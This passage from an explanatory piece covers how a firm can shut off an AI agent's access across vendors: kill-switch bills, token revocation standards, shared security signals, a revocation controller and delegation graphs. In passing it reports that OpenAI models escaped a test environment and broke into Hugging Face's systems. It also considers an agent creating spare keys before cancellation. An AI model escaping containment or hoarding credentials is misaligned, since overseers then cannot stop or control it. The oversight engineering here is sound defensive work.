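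Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked. Those servers also still held Power Peg, so they began to malfunction in the same way as the eighth. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

Removing recently installed code is a normal response to a fault, and it might have worked if all eight servers had been in the same state. Disconnecting the router from the market would have worked whatever each server contained, but it would also have interrupted legitimate business, since the router handled about 1% or more of all US trading in listed shares. The SEC found that Knight's technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Knight had set a $2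 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop an order.

The purchasing firm could make a similar mistake by restoring last month's version of its agent during an incident. The old version might lack a newer spending check, or use a key that everyone thought the firm had cancelled. Knight owned every server involved, but the firm would have to coordinate its repair with six other companies. The firm should block the agent's payments before looking for the fault.

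### Who may order a stop

Someone must also have the right to use these controls. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of technology should shut off AI that comes inside a company's business software. Legislators have mostly considered cases where a powerful model endangers the public instead.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. Companies that offer such a system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it would have to be able to stop the model from processing requests, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts, and shut the system down. Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI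 company Hugging Face.

After a serious incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to take any of these steps in proportion to the danger. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey in the meantime or face penalties of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to confirm that it had carried out the order, and the government would verify this through an audit, inspection or other review. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the government would not get a universal switch or direct access to the companies' servers.

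The bill might not have applied to the incident that prompted it. OpenAI's models escaped during an internal evaluation, and Tom's Hardware points out that the bill's definition of an incident excludes structured testing. Lieu makes a stronger case for the bill by citing the June export directive, when the government had no option between doing nothing and a shutdown that affected customers around the world.

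The bill does not mention credentials in other companies' systems. The purchasing firm is far too small to fall under it, though its model provider might. An order could then cut off the agent's model but none of its permissions. The government could also consider requiring the provider to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier model, in which case the purchasing agent might continue with little interruption. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed the bill as under consideration in mid-September, and the bill does not appear to have advanced since.

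Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States and leave its use to the developer. On September 16, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. According to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026), Paul feared that an open-ended rule would cover search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. His objection kept the bill from advancing by unanimous consent but did not defeat it. Kennedy describes the bill as applying to models, so it probably wouldn't cover the permissions an agent holds in other systems.

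A third proposal, the Stop Rogue AI Act, comes closer to the firm's problem. Two House members announced the bill on September 9. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology the job of working out methods for finding agents and keeping them under control. WLRN's coverage describes guidelines for tracking agents and monitoring their actions. These could help a company build its inventory, but they would not by themselves require a vendor to cancel a token.

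Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a "stop" button and to halt in a safe state when interrupted. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable in July. Article 14 is already law, but it will apply only from December 2, 2027, or from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026).

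An agent that buys office supplies is unlikely to count as high-risk, while one that ranks job applicants probably would. Article 14 doesn't mention permissions in third-party systems. A lawyer could argue that an agent has not halted "in a safe state" if its queued payments still go through, but the text doesn't settle this. Article 14 also gives the overseer no power over the company that holds the queue.

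Withdrawing an agent's legal authority is separate from withdrawing its access. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that current protocols can establish that an agent had technical authorization, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly gave it authority. They propose a registry that ties each agent to an identified person or company, with machine-readable legal terms that software evaluates when the agent acts. Revocation would be a "legal kill switch" that ends the agent's authority. It could take effect across companies, but only those that take part, which is one of the limits they acknowledge. The design still needs empirical testing.

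For now, the firm should tell its suppliers directly when it withdraws the agent's authority. Under ordinary agency law, a business that dismisses a human buyer may still have to honor the buyer's later orders if the supplier had no notice. A court might reason similarly about a software buyer, even if the firm had revoked every token before the order arrived.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps these laws leave. Gartner expects business customers, and possibly insurers, to ask whether a company can stop its AI if the provider's system goes wrong. The purchasing firm can ask its own vendors the same question and write the answers into its contracts. A useful clause would name the people who may order a stop, give the vendor a deadline in minutes, and require it to confirm what it has stopped. It would list the credentials and queued jobs the order covers, since "suspend the integration"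 could mean as little as Buildkite's control does for a personal token. It should also say when the vendor may stop the agent without an order and how soon it must tell the firm.

The firm needs this clause most in its contract with the company behind the research agent. That company controls whatever it has stored or passed on, and unless the contract requires it to act, it could treat an urgent stop order as an ordinary support request.

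## Making access to one system quick to revoke

After the office manager withdraws the agent's access to email, the mail server might refuse the agent's next request or keep accepting requests for another hour. This depends mainly on how the provider's servers check tokens. A customer usually can't change that design, but can ask about it before signing a contract and plan for the delay.

### Waiting for expiry or checking with the issuer

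The simplest design is to issue access tokens that last only a few minutes. Refusing to renew them stops the agent soon afterward, and nobody has to notify the mail server.

Introspection, in which the mail server queries the issuer at each request, can stop the agent sooner. RFC 7662, an Internet Engineering Task Force standard, defines the exchange. The issuer replies that the token is active or inactive, so a revocation can take effect at the next request. To avoid a query at every request, RFC 7662 lets the mail server store an answer and reuse it for a while, but the server may then keep accepting a revoked token until the stored answer expires.

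A list of revoked tokens is a compromise between these designs. The issuer publishes the list, and each receiving system downloads a copy every few minutes and checks tokens against it. This avoids a query for every request, but a token revoked just after one download will work until the next. In *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft for the US standards agency NIST, Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025) suggested that cloud providers consider Token Status List, a proposed standard for sharing this kind of information.

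### What a revocation request does

Whichever design a provider uses, somebody has to tell the provider to end the agent's access. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (RFC 7009; Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines a standard request for this. The agent's program sends the token to the authorization server with credentials that identify the program. If the credentials are valid and the server issued the token to that program, the server invalidates the token. Otherwise it refuses the request.

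RFC 7009 requires servers to support revoking refresh tokens and recommends that they also support revoking access tokens. If the program sends a refresh token and the server can revoke access tokens, the server should also invalidate every access token from the same grant. If the program sends an access token, the server may revoke the refresh token too. If it doesn't, the agent could use the refresh token to get another access token a moment later, so whoever stops the agent should send the refresh token.

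RFC 7009 calls for a revoked token to become invalid immediately, but accepts that some servers may receive the revocation later than others. It asks implementers to minimize this delay but sets no maximum. It also forbids programs from using a token after the server confirms the revocation, but a malfunctioning or hijacked agent may well break that rule.

The server's confirmation can be misleading because it returns the same success code, 200, whether it has revoked a working token or received an invalid one. Lodderstedt and colleagues reason that a program couldn't do anything useful with an error, and that an invalid token is already unusable. But if an administrator pastes in a token with its last character missing, the server still returns 200 and the real token keeps working. If the server returns 503, which means the service is unavailable, the program must assume that the token still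 exists and may try again later.

Only the program that received a token can revoke it this way, so the firm may be unable to send the request if the program has crashed or an attacker controls it. The firm could keep copies of the tokens elsewhere, but thieves could then steal them from there too. In an emergency, withdrawing the grant through the provider's admin console is usually better.

An agent or attacker may also have used a token to create access that outlasts it. *The Token Was Not a Session. It Was a Signing Dependency* (Wes, 2026) describes a security test by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, in which a stolen refresh token led to a new application credential. That credential survived the initial response, which focused on the user's account. Revoking the refresh token might not have helped either, because RFC 7009 extends revocation only to tokens from the same grant.

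### Calculating the exposure window

The exposure window has so far begun with the decision to stop the agent. For planning, it helps to start the clock earlier, when staff first have a reason to stop it, because the agent keeps acting while they decide. For each system:

*exposure window = time to decide + time to deliver the order + the longer of remaining token life and cache life*

Cache life is how long the receiving system can reuse a stored approval. If the system checks with the issuer, revocation ends the token early, so only the cache life matters. If it checks signatures alone, the firm should assume the token has its full lifetime left, since the agent may have renewed it just before the revocation. The formula assumes that the receiving system discards a stored approval when the token expires. If it doesn't, the firm should add the cache life to the remaining token life.

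The table applies the formula to the purchasing agent, with times in minutes. All the figures are invented, though a real firm would have to get some of them from its vendors or from tests. They are for a case where the firm also prevents the agent from renewing its access, and different people send the six orders at the same time.

| System | Decide | Deliver | Longest access can last after that | Exposure window | With 5-minute tokens |
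|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email | 10 | 2 | 60, because the server checks only signatures | 72 | 17 |
| Customer database | 10 | 5 | 5, because it checks with the issuer but stores the answer | 20 | 20 |
| Payment card | 10 | 5 | 10, because the card company stores approvals of the key | 25 | 25 |
| Cloud account | 10 | 5 | 5, while the permission change takes effect | 20 | 20 |
| Ticketing system | 10 | 5 | 15, for an order already in the queue | 30 | 30 |
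| Research agent | 10 | 240 | 60, because the systems it uses check only signatures | 310 | 255 |

The ticketing system has no token to expire, so the time a queued order can still go through takes its place in the formula.

The agent's overall exposure window is 310 minutes. The average across the six systems is about 80 minutes, but that doesn't matter if the research agent is still using the firm's permission in the fifth hour. Wes likewise treats an incident as contained only when the last important system stops accepting the compromised access.

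An agent can still do more harm through a system that is faster to revoke. If the research agent can only look up suppliers, five hours of extra searching may do little harm. The card's window is only 25 minutes, but an agent that pays an invoice every ten seconds could make 150 payments in that time. If one employee has to send all the orders, they should start with the card.

Skipping a step can also change which system is slowest. The cloud account takes 20 minutes only because an administrator removes the permissions behind the current session. If the administrator only blocks new sessions, the existing one could last its full 12 hours, making the exposure window 735 minutes.

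### What five-minute tokens cost

Five-minute tokens would cut the email window from 72 minutes to 17. They would not shorten the window for the four systems where token life doesn't set the delay. The total would fall only to 255 minutes, because the company behind the research agent would still take four hours to act on the order. If a contract required that company to act within ten minutes, the research agent's window would be 80 minutes even with one-hour tokens.

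A shorter token lifetime means more requests to the issuer. An agent that runs continuously renews a one-hour token 24 times a day and a five-minute token 288 times. For a provider with 100,000 such agents, the average would rise from about 28 renewals per second to about 333.

Introspection could add more or less load than this, depending on how busy the agent is. If the agent makes 2,000 email requests a day, the mail server makes 2,000 queries. A single server that stores each answer for five minutes could make at most 288 queries a day, with the same five-minute delay after a revocation.

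Short-lived tokens also make agents more dependent on the issuer's uptime. If the issuer is down for ten minutes and agents renew their tokens only at expiry, about one in six agents with one-hour tokens would lose access, assuming renewals are evenly spread, while every agent with five-minute tokens would. Renewing early would help a little, but not in an outage longer than the token's life.

With introspection, an outage of the checking system affects the next request that has no stored answer. The receiving system must then either fail closed and refuse the request, or fail open and allow it. Failing open lets a revoked token work again, so it is a poor choice for payments but may be acceptable for reading a stationery catalog.

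An outage can also prevent a revocation order from reaching the issuer. Short-lived tokens still expire without an order, and the agent can't renew them while the issuer is down. Five minutes is probably a sensible lifetime for an agent that can send email to anyone, if the firm can tolerate occasional interruptions.

### When several programs share a key

Suppose the firm has also given the purchasing agent's card key to its accounting program and to a second agent that books travel. The card company can't tell the three apart, so if the purchasing agent malfunctions, the firm can't cancel its key without also cutting off the other two.

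The firm could first give new keys to the two healthy programs and then cancel the old one, but the purchasing agent could keep paying in the meantime. If each replacement takes 15 minutes, the card is exposed for 55 minutes instead of 25. The delay may achieve nothing if all three programs read their key from the same settings, because the purchasing agent will then get the new key too.

Giving each agent a separate key avoids this choice. The firm can cancel the purchasing agent's key immediately without interrupting travel bookings, so staff have less reason to hesitate. The agent must not have permission to create its own keys, or it could make a spare before anyone cancels the first.

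### Limiting tokens by use or by holder

A provider can also limit how many times a token works. An agent that places an order every ten seconds could place 360 orders with a one-hour token. If each token allows one order and the issuer issues only one at a time, the agent can place at most one more order after the issuer stops issuing tokens. Galluzzo and Regenscheid advised providers and agencies to consider single-use or very short-lived access tokens for high-risk applications.

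Single-use tokens require more record-keeping. All of the receiving system's servers need to share a record of used tokens, or an agent could use the same token on two servers at once. If the connection fails just after a payment, the agent may not know whether the payment went through, and a new token would let it pay twice. A single-use token also needs an expiry time, since the agent could otherwise save it for next month. The one remaining order could still be for 400 monitors, so the firm also needs a limit on the amount.

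Another approach is to bind a token to a secret key. The agent's program must prove that it holds the key whenever it uses the token, for example by signing each request, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. This could have protected the tokens stolen from Context.ai, but only if the intruder couldn't also take or use the keys.

Binding alone doesn't stop a malfunctioning agent, because the agent has the key. But if the firm keeps the secret key in hardware that won't release a copy, it can also stop the agent from signing new requests by disabling the key there. This would work even at a mail server that never contacts the issuer, as long as the server demands a fresh signature each time. Open connections and requests the agent has already signed might still work for a short time.

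### What NIST recommends

NIST (2026) released the final version of Interagency Report 8587, its guidance on protecting tokens, on September 15, 2026. According to *CISA and NIST Issue Guidance to Protect Cloud Identity Tokens* (Mascellino, 2026), the report recommends that access and identity tokens last no more than an hour and requires systems to reject expired ones. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses federal agencies and their cloud providers. It covers the signed tokens that AI agents use, but NIST and CISA are still developing guidelines for the wider risks of agents' access.

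Galluzzo and Regenscheid's draft of December 2025 had the same one-hour limit. They also asked providers to let customers set the lifetime, and allowed adjustments where a provider could revoke tokens or detect stolen ones. Some common settings exceed an hour. Microsoft's identity platform gives access tokens a random lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes by default, as Identity Authority's *Token Lifetime* explains, and some long-lived tokens last about 20 to 28 hours.

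One hour is best treated as a maximum. The purchasing agent's email token already meets that limit, yet the agent could still send email for 72 minutes after staff first had a reason to stop it. The report mainly covers tokens with a particular type of digital signature, according to Help Net Security's *NIST and CISA finalize playbook to stop token theft and forgery* (2026). The card key is outside that main scope because it is a static key and has no such signature.

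According to Biometric Update's *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, the final report describes ways for companies to share the status of revoked tokens, but it doesn't promise instant revocation. It notes that revocation across a whole system isn't always possible when services can validate tokens without a central check. The draft went further, warning that revoking every access token associated with one user could be technically impossible. It therefore required providers to explain to agencies how they revoke tokens and how far the revocation extends. A private firm can ask its vendors for the same explanation.

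The clearest changes from the draft concern signing keys, which issuers use to sign tokens. If an issuer withdraws a signing key, receiving systems should reject every token signed with it, including those of agents that are working properly. Revoking individual tokens is not enough to stop a thief who has the key, because the thief can forge new ones. In an attack that NIST cites, foreign actors forged tokens with a stolen key and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency, according to Help Net Security.

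The draft based the maximum period for using a signing key on how a provider had deployed its system. It recommended 30 days for a cloud service that shared keys among customers, three months for one with separate keys, and a year for a system on an agency's own premises. The final version bases the period on risk, with no more than 90 days for high-impact systems and preferably less than a year for others. A high-impact cloud service with shared keys can therefore use a key for longer than under the draft, while a high-impact system on an agency's premises has to replace its key sooner.

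NIST also relaxed a requirement that high-impact systems use dedicated security hardware for signing. Biometric Update reports that providers may now use other isolated environments. MeriTalk's *CISA, NIST Finalize Cloud Identity Token Security Guidelines* reports that the final version adds references to standards for revoking tokens and sharing security signals, and some general considerations for AI. None of these changes shortens the email token's lifetime.

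### Revoking a key that has leaked

Under RFC 7009, only the program that received a token can revoke it, so the standard is little help to a stranger who finds a token on a public website. In March 2026, GitHub (2026) expanded a service that lets anyone with a copy of a GitHub token submit it for revocation without logging in. If the token is valid, GitHub revokes it, immediately removes any access it gave to an organization's account, and emails the owner. The service accepts two kinds of personal access token, OAuth app tokens, and the access and refresh tokens that a GitHub App uses on behalf of a person.

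A company can use the service to cancel many of its own tokens at once. It accepts 60 requests an hour with up to 1,000 tokens each, so one sender could submit 60,000 tokens in an hour. But the sender must have the actual tokens, so an inventory that lists only their names isn't enough. GitHub also can't reactivate a revoked token, so if one is revoked by mistake, its owner has to create a new one and update every program that used the old one. The service doesn't accept the tokens that a GitHub App uses when it acts as itself, which an AI agent may well hold. It also can't revoke credentials from other companies.

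*This Key Will Self-Destruct* (Honea, 2026) proposes an Open Revocable Key Standard that would build revocation into API keys in general. The goal is for every leaked credential to be "dead, or dying, within sixty seconds of being found". For the purchasing firm's card key, that would be much faster than the 25 minutes in the table, but the standard is still a proposal, and the card company would have to adopt it. The sixty seconds also start only when someone finds the leak, so a thief who keeps a stolen key private could use it for months. The firm should also ask the card company for a key that expires on its own.

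## Sending one revocation to systems with different owners

Each of the six vendors can end access only to its own system, so the firm must notify all six. Several standards let one company's software send another's a notice that access should end. None of them works with all six systems in the example, so the firm also needs its own program to send the remaining revocation orders and track the responses.

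### How a signal travels between companies

The OpenID Foundation published the final version of its Shared Signals Framework in September 2025, after more than six years of work by tens of companies, according to Tulshibagwale (2025), who co-wrote it. *OpenID Shared Signals Framework Specification 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Cappalli and colleagues, 2025) defines how one company sends security events to another. A companion standard usually called CAEP, *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), defines the events that matter most here, including one called "session revoked".

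Suppose the customer database accepts such events from the firm's identity provider. The identity provider is then the "transmitter" and the database vendor is the "receiver". A revocation takes six steps:

1. The database vendor's software sets up a stream with the identity provider and lists the types of event it wants. The identity provider replies with the types it will send.
2. Later, an administrator at the firm ends the agent's session at the identity provider.
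3. The identity provider writes a "session revoked" event that names itself, the intended receiver and the agent's account. It signs the event so that the vendor can detect a forgery.
4. The identity provider delivers the event. With push delivery, it sends the event to an address the vendor has supplied. With poll delivery, it holds the event until the vendor's software asks for it.
5. The vendor's software checks the signature, the sender and the intended receiver, then stores the event and acknowledges it.
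6. The vendor decides what to do.

The sixth step is the weakest because the event only reports that the identity provider has ended a session, and the vendor doesn't have to end anything in response. In *RFC 8935*, the standard for push delivery, Backman, Jones and colleagues state that these events "are not commands" and that receivers may ignore any that don't interest them. The framework lets each pair of companies agree to treat an event as anything from useful information to an order the receiver must enforce, so the firm should write the response it expects into the vendor's contract.

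An acknowledgement shows that the vendor received the event, but not what it chose to do about it. In push delivery, the receiver returns code 202 once it has checked and stored the event, and it should leave any further work until afterward. In poll delivery, the receiver acknowledges the event by listing its identifier in a later request. *RFC 8936* (Backman, Jones and colleagues) recommends that it do so before acting on the event. The identity provider will therefore usually receive the acknowledgement while the agent still has access. The vendor may also fail to pass the event on internally. *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reports experiments in which some gateways kept allowing an agent's actions after a receiver had acknowledged and stored the revocation.

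Events can arrive late or not at all. If a vendor polls every ten minutes, a revocation may wait that long, although the vendor can avoid the delay by keeping a request open until an event is ready. The sender may discard events that go uncollected for too long. It may also drop events from a paused stream, and it saves none for a disabled one. A working stream may carry nothing for months, so it can be hard to distinguish from a broken one. The framework provides a harmless test message, called a verification event, to check whether the stream works. The firm should ask its identity provider to send one regularly and report any that a vendor fails to acknowledge.

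### Whether an event can name an agent

The framework covers "human or robotic principals", and an event can identify an application as well as a user, so it can identify an agent. However, neither specification has an event type for agents or a field that marks an account as belonging to an agent.

*CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026), a draft of the minimum requirements for products to work together, requires support for only two ways of naming an account in a revocation. These are an email address and an account identifier combined with the name of its issuer. A revocation that every compliant product can read will therefore name the agent as an ordinary account. A product can also comply by handling only one of three uses, so a compliant product might report insecure laptops but do nothing about revoked sessions.

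Naming the account in a revocation event works well if the agent has its own account. But according to Microsoft, agents most commonly use a signed-in person's identity and permissions. If the purchasing agent works through the office manager's account, an event naming that account could also sign out the manager.

The firm could name both the manager and the agent's application, so that the event applies only to sessions that match both, but some vendors' software may not support the application part. If the identity provider has marked that part as critical, the software must discard the whole event, and the agent keeps its access. If it hasn't, the software may ignore that part and sign the manager out everywhere. Giving the agent its own account avoids this problem.

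Support for the framework varies. SailPoint's *Shared Signals Framework (SSF)* describes a transmitter that sends session revocations when certain details of a person's or program's identity record change. Keycloak, an open-source identity provider, has an experimental transmitter, which Liu and colleagues used in their tests. Employees of Okta, Amazon and Cisco helped write the framework, but this doesn't show which of those companies' products accept its events. The firm should ask each vendor whether it sends events, receives them or both, and whether a "session revoked" event ends tokens the vendor issued itself.

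### Asking a vendor to revoke every token

RFC 7009 lets only the program that received a token revoke it. *Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026) proposes a request that an outside party, such as the firm's identity provider or a security tool, could send to a vendor. The sender names a user and doesn't need a copy of any token. The vendor must then revoke all of that user's refresh tokens and require a new sign-in before it issues more. It should also invalidate the user's access tokens, but this is optional because some systems can't do it.

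The vendor returns code 204 when it has accepted the request and started processing it. Some tokens may still be valid at that point. A vendor that can't invalidate access tokens may return the same code, so a 204 doesn't confirm that the tokens are invalid.

The latest version of the draft adds an optional completion notice. Once the vendor has revoked all the tokens, it can send a CAEP "session revoked" event to the requester. This would be much better evidence of revocation than the 204 response, but the two companies have to set up an event stream in advance.

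Parecki wrote the draft for human users. The firm could probably use it for an agent that has its own user account, but requiring a new sign-in might not stop the agent. An agent with a stored secret may be able to sign in again within seconds, without a person typing a password or approving a prompt, so the firm should also disable the account. If the agent uses the office manager's account instead, the request could sign the manager out of every device.

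Parecki's draft expired in August 2026 and has no formal standing at the Internet Engineering Task Force. Vendors can still build it into their products, but the firm shouldn't count on it unless a vendor documents support for it.

### Removing the agent's account through SCIM

SCIM, the System for Cross-domain Identity Management, is an older and more widely used standard. A company's identity provider uses it to create, change and remove accounts at other vendors. Okta and Microsoft's Entra can send SCIM requests, and many business products accept them, though sometimes only on expensive plans. South finds that SCIM can help companies manage their agents centrally.

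To remove the purchasing agent, the identity provider asks the vendor to deactivate or delete the agent's account. Deactivating it is usually better during an incident because investigators may need the account's history, and the firm can restore the account after a false alarm.

SCIM manages accounts but leaves each vendor to decide what happens to tokens, API keys and scheduled jobs. Two vendors could both report that a removal request succeeded, even though one ends the agent's access immediately and the other lets its tokens work until they expire. The core standard defines users and groups but not agents, so an agent usually appears as a user. Some identity providers also send SCIM changes in batches, so the firm should find out how often its provider sends them.

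### Microsoft's continuous access evaluation

Microsoft has built a system based on CAEP into its own cloud. Entra sends events to services such as Exchange Online. When an app presents a token, the service checks whether an event has affected the token's account. If one has, the service can refuse the token even if it hasn't expired.

The delay depends on what the administrator changes. When someone disables an account or revokes a user's sessions, Microsoft aims to respond in near real time but allows up to 15 minutes. The services enforce rules about network addresses immediately. Changes to group membership or access policies can take up to a day, although Microsoft has reduced this to two hours for some policy updates. An administrator who needs to stop an agent quickly should therefore disable its account, not just remove it from a group.

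Restoring access can take longer than revoking it. If an administrator disables an account and quickly enables it again, Exchange Online typically takes 35 to 40 minutes to recognize the account as enabled.

Independent tests found that revocation was faster than the documented maximum but had narrow coverage. Insinuator's *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026) reports measurements by the security firm ERNW. SharePoint and Teams usually refused a revoked user's token within 10 to 40 seconds. Exchange often took up to five minutes. Microsoft Graph, a general interface to data in Microsoft's cloud, took from a few seconds to several minutes for the same type of event. ERNW measured each combination only three times, so these figures are rough.

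The testers also examined tokens for 740 Microsoft services and other resources and found that only 33 supported the feature. Azure Storage and Azure Key Vault, which holds customers' secrets, were among those that showed no sign of supporting it. Even when a service supports the feature, the app has to request this kind of token, and some of Microsoft's own apps regularly didn't.

Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects events to end them when necessary. ERNW found the longer lifetime at seven of the 33. If no event ends such a token, an agent could keep its access for about a day longer than with an ordinary token.

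Coverage is narrower still for accounts that belong to software. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, the feature covers only requests sent to Microsoft Graph. Three events can trigger a revocation: someone disables the account, someone deletes it, or Microsoft rates it as high risk. The feature excludes "managed identities", software accounts whose credentials Microsoft handles.

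Office 365 IT Pros' *Revoking Access Tokens for Risky Service Principals* (2026) discusses an August post on Microsoft's community site that calls this "instant revocation". Microsoft allows 15 minutes for critical events, so "instant" is probably best understood as a goal. Revocation can still stop work in progress. SailPoint's *Continuous Access Evaluation* explains that a long job fails if an administrator disables the account behind SailPoint's Entra integration while the job is running.

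The system can't reach the purchasing firm's card company. Microsoft offers no public interface for other companies to connect their services, though customers of its Global Secure Access product get some indirect protection.

### A revocation controller

A firm with such a mixture of vendors can build a revocation controller, a program that keeps a list of permissions that should no longer exist and works through it until none remain in the vendors' records. The controller has an adapter for each vendor, a small piece of code that turns "revoke this permission" into a request the vendor accepts. One adapter might send a SCIM request and another might delete an API key.

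The controller gives each permission one of three statuses:

- **Confirmed:** the vendor's records show that the permission is gone, and the longest known delay on the vendor's servers has passed.
- **Refused:** the vendor has rejected the latest request.
- **Unknown:** anything else, including a request that the vendor has accepted but not finished, or one that received no answer.

The following pseudocode shows the main loop:

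```
for each permission to revoke:
    save item (permission, vendor, first method, deadline,
               status = "unknown", next_try = now)

every 30 seconds, for all saved items at the same time:
    if item.status is not "confirmed" and now >= item.next_try:
        answer = adapter.revoke(item)        # must be safe to repeat
        if answer is "refused":
            item.status = "refused"
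        else:                               # accepted, timed out, unclear
            item.status = "unknown"
        item.next_try = now + delay
        if answer is "refused" or now >= item.deadline:
            item.method = next fallback
            item.deadline = now + time allowed for it
            alert staff

    if adapter.check(item) is "removed":
        item.status = "confirmed"
    else if item.status is "confirmed":      # access may have returned
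        item.status = "unknown"
        item.next_try = now
    save item
```

The controller saves the list before it contacts anyone, so a crash can't erase the decision to stop the agent. It sends each revocation order before checking the vendor's records, since a slow check would give the agent more time to act. After confirming that a permission is revoked, the controller keeps checking it in case an employee reconnects the agent or an old setup script recreates its access.

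Requests must be safe to repeat. Deleting a particular key twice is harmless, but asking for a replacement key twice may create two keys. If a repeated request returns "not found", the first one probably worked and its response was lost, but on a first attempt "not found" may mean that the controller used the wrong identifier and the agent still has access. The adapter should therefore count "not found" as removal only if it has previously found the permission under the same identifier.

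Backman and colleagues note that resending a message is unlikely to help when the receiver can't read it, but may help after a network failure or once the sender has renewed its expired credentials. The controller should wait longer after each failed attempt, so that it doesn't overload a vendor that is already having trouble.

The controller is a security risk, because anyone who takes it over could shut down much of the firm's work. Parecki warns of this danger for global revocation requests and recommends credentials that allow only revocation. The firm should give the controller these credentials wherever vendors offer them, and run it on a machine the agent can't reach.

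### When a vendor has no revocation interface

Many integrations support none of these standards. *Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to tools and data. Of these, 53% relied on static API keys or personal access tokens, and only 8.5% used OAuth. Ganesan proposes keeping an agent's keys in secure hardware and destroying them when a Shared Signals revocation arrives, but has not yet built a full version.

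If a vendor has no revocation interface, the firm can work through five fallbacks in this order. The controller can carry out some through the vendor's ordinary administrative tools, and staff have to do the rest.

1. **Disable the account.** This is the best first step if the agent has its own account, because it may block several credentials at once. In Entra, disabling an agent's identity prevents it from receiving new tokens but keeps its record, as Microsoft explains. Administrators can also disable a "blueprint", the template behind a group of agents, according to Microsoft. If the agent shares the office manager's account, the firm should skip this step.
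2. **Remove the app's grant.** This withdraws the agent's permission without locking out the manager, although an access token may work until it expires.
3. **Rotate the key.** The firm deletes the old key and keeps its replacement where the agent can't read it.
4. **Block the network route.** The firm stops its own server from connecting to the vendor.
5. **Telephone the vendor.** Staff should ask for written confirmation that names the permission and the time it ended.

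The first three fallbacks take effect at the vendor, so they can stop the agent wherever it is running. Blocking the network route stops only requests from the firm's own server. If a vendor is known to be slow, staff should phone it at the start while the controller tries everything else.

### Running the controller for the purchasing agent

Suppose the firm decides at 10:00 to stop the purchasing agent, and the controller sends its first orders within seconds. The results below are invented, but the vendors' delays match those in the earlier exposure-window table.

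| System | What the firm does | How the vendor responds | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | Controller removes the agent's grant | Accepts, but the mail server may honor an existing token for 60 minutes | Unknown until 11:00, then confirmed |
| Customer database | Identity provider sends a "session revoked" event; controller removes the grant at 10:05 | Acknowledges the event but leaves the token active; then removes the grant | Confirmed at 10:10 |
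| Payment card | Controller deletes the key, then tries again at 10:01 | No answer the first time; "not found" the second | Confirmed at 10:11 |
| Cloud account | Controller removes the permissions behind the agent's role | Accepts; the change takes five minutes | Confirmed at 10:05 |
| Ticketing system | Controller tries to delete the repeat order; an administrator deletes it by hand at 10:10 | Refuses the controller's request because its account lacks permission; accepts the administrator's | Refused, then confirmed at 10:25 |
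| Research agent | Staff telephone the company | Opens a support case; reports at 14:00 that it has revoked the permission | Unknown |

The database vendor uses "session revoked" events to sign people out of its website, but these events don't affect the agent's refresh token, which the vendor itself issued. The controller detects this only because it checks the vendor's list of connected apps after sending the event. If it had treated the vendor's acknowledgement as success, the agent could have kept reading customers' order histories indefinitely.

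Automation makes a modest difference to the card. Deleting the key by hand took five minutes in the earlier example, while the controller can be sure the key is deleted after one. If the agent pays an invoice every ten seconds, saving four minutes prevents 24 payments. The total exposure window is still 310 minutes: the ten minutes before 10:00 when staff are deciding, four hours for the research agent's company to act, and another hour for its tokens to expire.

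By 15:00 the controller has confirmed the revocation on five of the six systems. The research agent's company has said in writing that it revoked the permission, but the firm can't read the company's records, so the controller still lists that revocation as unknown. The firm still needs to find out whether the company passed the permission to anyone else.

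## Revoking an agent that shares or passes on permission

Suppose company A, which runs the research agent, now reports that it did pass the permission on. Its agent sends some of its work to company B's price-checking agent. Company A adds that the firm's travel-booking agent also uses the research agent, to look up hotels and airlines. The firm must now work out which agents should stop, as well as whether a token still works, which is all it needs to know when there is a single token. This is because the research agent has permission from two of the firm's agents and has shared it with another company.

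A delegation graph shows who passed permission to whom. Each arrow is one delegation, and the firm is the root, where the permission starts. This graph covers a single permission, the right to look up suppliers in the firm's name:

```
        +--> purchasing agent --+
firm ---+                       +--> research agent --> price checker
        +--> travel agent ------+

[------ run by the firm -------]     [ company A ]      [ company B ]
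```

### Which agents should lose their permission

Liu, Yu and Jiang's *VERA* (August 2026) gives a rule for this. Call the graph G and the withdrawn delegation e, and let reach(G) be the set of agents that the arrows lead to from the root. The agents that should lose their permission are:

*T(e, G) = reach(G) − reach(G − e)*

These are the agents that the root could reach before the withdrawal but not after. An agent is in this set exactly when every path from the root to it uses e, since any path that avoided e would remain.

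Suppose the firm withdraws only the purchasing agent's delegation to the research agent. Before the withdrawal, reach(G) contains all four agents, and it still does afterward because the path through the travel agent remains. The difference between the two sets is empty, so no agent should lose the permission entirely.

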